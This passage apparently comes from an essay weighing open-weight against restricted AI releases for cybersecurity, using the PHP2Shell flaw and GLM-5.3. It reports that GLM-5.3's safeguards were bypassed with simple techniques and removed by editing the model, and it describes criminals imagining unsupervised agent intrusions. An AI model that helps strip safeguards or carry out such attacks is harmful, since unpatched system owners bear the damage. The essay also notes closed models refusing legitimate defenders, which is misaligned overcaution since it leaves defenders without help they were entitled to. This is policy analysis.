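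The result also fits what happened with PHP. Every copy of a given Firefox version is nearly the same, so one exploit could work on many computers. The firewalls that an attacker took over in October were similarly uniform, but ordinary PHP servers were not. Open models are therefore probably more dangerous for uniform products than for software that each owner sets up differently. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

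### Did attackers use open-weight models?

PHP2Shell is poor evidence about open models because defenders used closed models to find the flaws. Evidence from attacks would be better, but little of it is public. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

Lambert had gone further and argued that public information ties most documented attacks to closed models. He may well be right about the documented attacks, but they are a biased sample. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see what people ask their models to do, and they publish reports on misuse. Nobody can write such a report about a model running on a criminal's own machine. If attackers moved from closed models to open ones, the number of documented cases could fall.

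Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks attackers have good reason to make that move. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for and block abuse.

Dream's evidence from the firewall attacks is only a hint, because it doesn't show what the attacker did with the Chinese models on the attack platform or whether the attacker ran them from downloaded weights.

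The weeks after the PHP release are better evidence for Lambert than the quiet September he relied on. During those weeks, attackers could study the fix and use GLM-5.3, a free model that was close to Mythos at building exploits, yet few successful attacks became known. If GLM-5.3 had turned every amateur into a capable attacker, a wave of hacked websites would have been likely.

But nobody knows how many attackers tried GLM-5.3 on PHP, or how well they used it. Criminals may need more than two months to build a new model into their work. PHP may also have been an unusually hard target for such a model.

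### The case for restricting open releases

The simplest argument for restricting open-weight models is that a release is permanent. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

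Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted about GLM-5.2 in June. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models. The most thorough method was to edit the model so that it rarely refused anything. Blanco reports that this cost Anthropic's team about $4,400 in computing on the first attempt and barely reduced the model's abilities. Blanco also reports that several developers had published similarly edited versions within days of the release.

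These percentages measure how often the model complied. The safeguard tests didn't run any code, so they don't show whether the attacks would have worked. Anthropic was also testing a competitor's product against its own. Even so, Irregular recorded no refusals and Epoch encountered none, so GLM-5.3's safeguards probably would not stop a determined attacker.

This would most hurt people who cannot update their systems. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo, quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial equipment, cameras and building controls, because owners often don't know what devices they have and rarely patch them. Epoch's researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months to arrive. These concerns gained weight in October because many servers still ran versions of PHP that the project no longer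 repairs. A month without a disaster should not reassure these owners much, because their systems will still be vulnerable when better models come out.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe imagines criminals using such models to run teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with little supervision. He argues that no single task holds most criminals back, so a private assistant that helps with many tasks could change their business more than one brilliant exploit. If he is right, tests of exploit-building measure only part of the danger.

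### The case for openness

Saxe still opposes restricting either open or closed models. He concedes that people can make open models even more useful to attackers than closed ones, by removing their safety training and training them to carry out attacks. But he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so in his view defenders have more to gain from a new tool. He adds that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for a few years without transforming crime.

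This argument works best for well-run companies. Defenders as a group may have more computers than attackers, but the owner of a forgotten website has no security team, and an attacker needs only one weak target. Saxe himself writes that the outcome depends on who adopts the new abilities and how fast. In October the Internet Archive applied its fixes overnight, but most PHP users took far longer.

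The Archive is also an example of a defender running models on its own machines, which it did to simulate attacks. In the message Mowshowitz reproduces, the founder doesn't name those models or explain why the Archive chose them. A plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to carry out even simulated attacks. The Archive's experience supports openness only in part, because its staff wrote the fixes with Claude, a closed model.

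A clearer case came from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* appears to describe the same incident. Users of a closed model had accidentally started a serious cyberattack, and other closed models failed to help the defenders because of their guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This is the kind of evidence needed to support Lambert's claim about balance, because an open model gave the defenders help that the closed ones had refused.

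It is still one incident, and companies with closed models could solve that problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated. The October events partly support Papadatos, since a good defence at one organisation did not protect the many others that had not installed the fix.

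The case for open-weight models also rests on access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai gains customers from this argument, but the problem is real, because most of the organisations that had to deal with PHP2Shell were never going to be Glasswing partners. However, closed models that anyone can buy fill much of the gap, and Calif used one to find the PHP flaw.

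Some critics of restriction worry more about power and priorities. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases could concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The PHP case fits the second concern. Its repair stalled in 2024 because a small team could not agree on a solution, which no rule about AI models would have changed. But governments can fund maintenance and restrict models at the same time, so the two compete less than the Stimson Center suggests.

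### What a delay is worth

Tom Uren thinks the argument is already over. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), he takes a June warning from the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security agencies to mean that they no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from malicious people. The release of GLM-5.3 two months later largely proved him right about Mythos itself.

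Even so, restricting a new closed model delays attackers' access to a similar one by roughly four to seven months, on the estimates above. That is longer than the ten weeks the PHP team needed, so a project that learns of a flaw on the first day could repair it and leave users some weeks or months to update. The delay would not help old devices that nobody maintains.

The delay helps only if the early users find the right flaws. The PHP Foundation had a scan with Mythos months before GLM-5.3 existed, but it didn't understand how serious its problem was until the reports in August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 were about to be released. For nearly eight weeks, anyone could download a model close to Mythos while PHP was still unpatched, and an attacker with the right idea about where to look might have found the problem before it was fixed.

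Delaying the open models themselves would be much harder. The strongest ones come from Chinese companies, and a US ban on publishing weights would not bind Z.ai. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints and before the weights are published. Chinese developers have begun to wait briefly on their own. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and on the podcast Lambert and Brand discussed a similar gap for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company had promised by 4 November. Brand said that model makers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks, which also keeps other companies from selling access to it during that time. Two weeks is enough to test a model's safeguards, but the PHP team would have needed longer to finish its repair.
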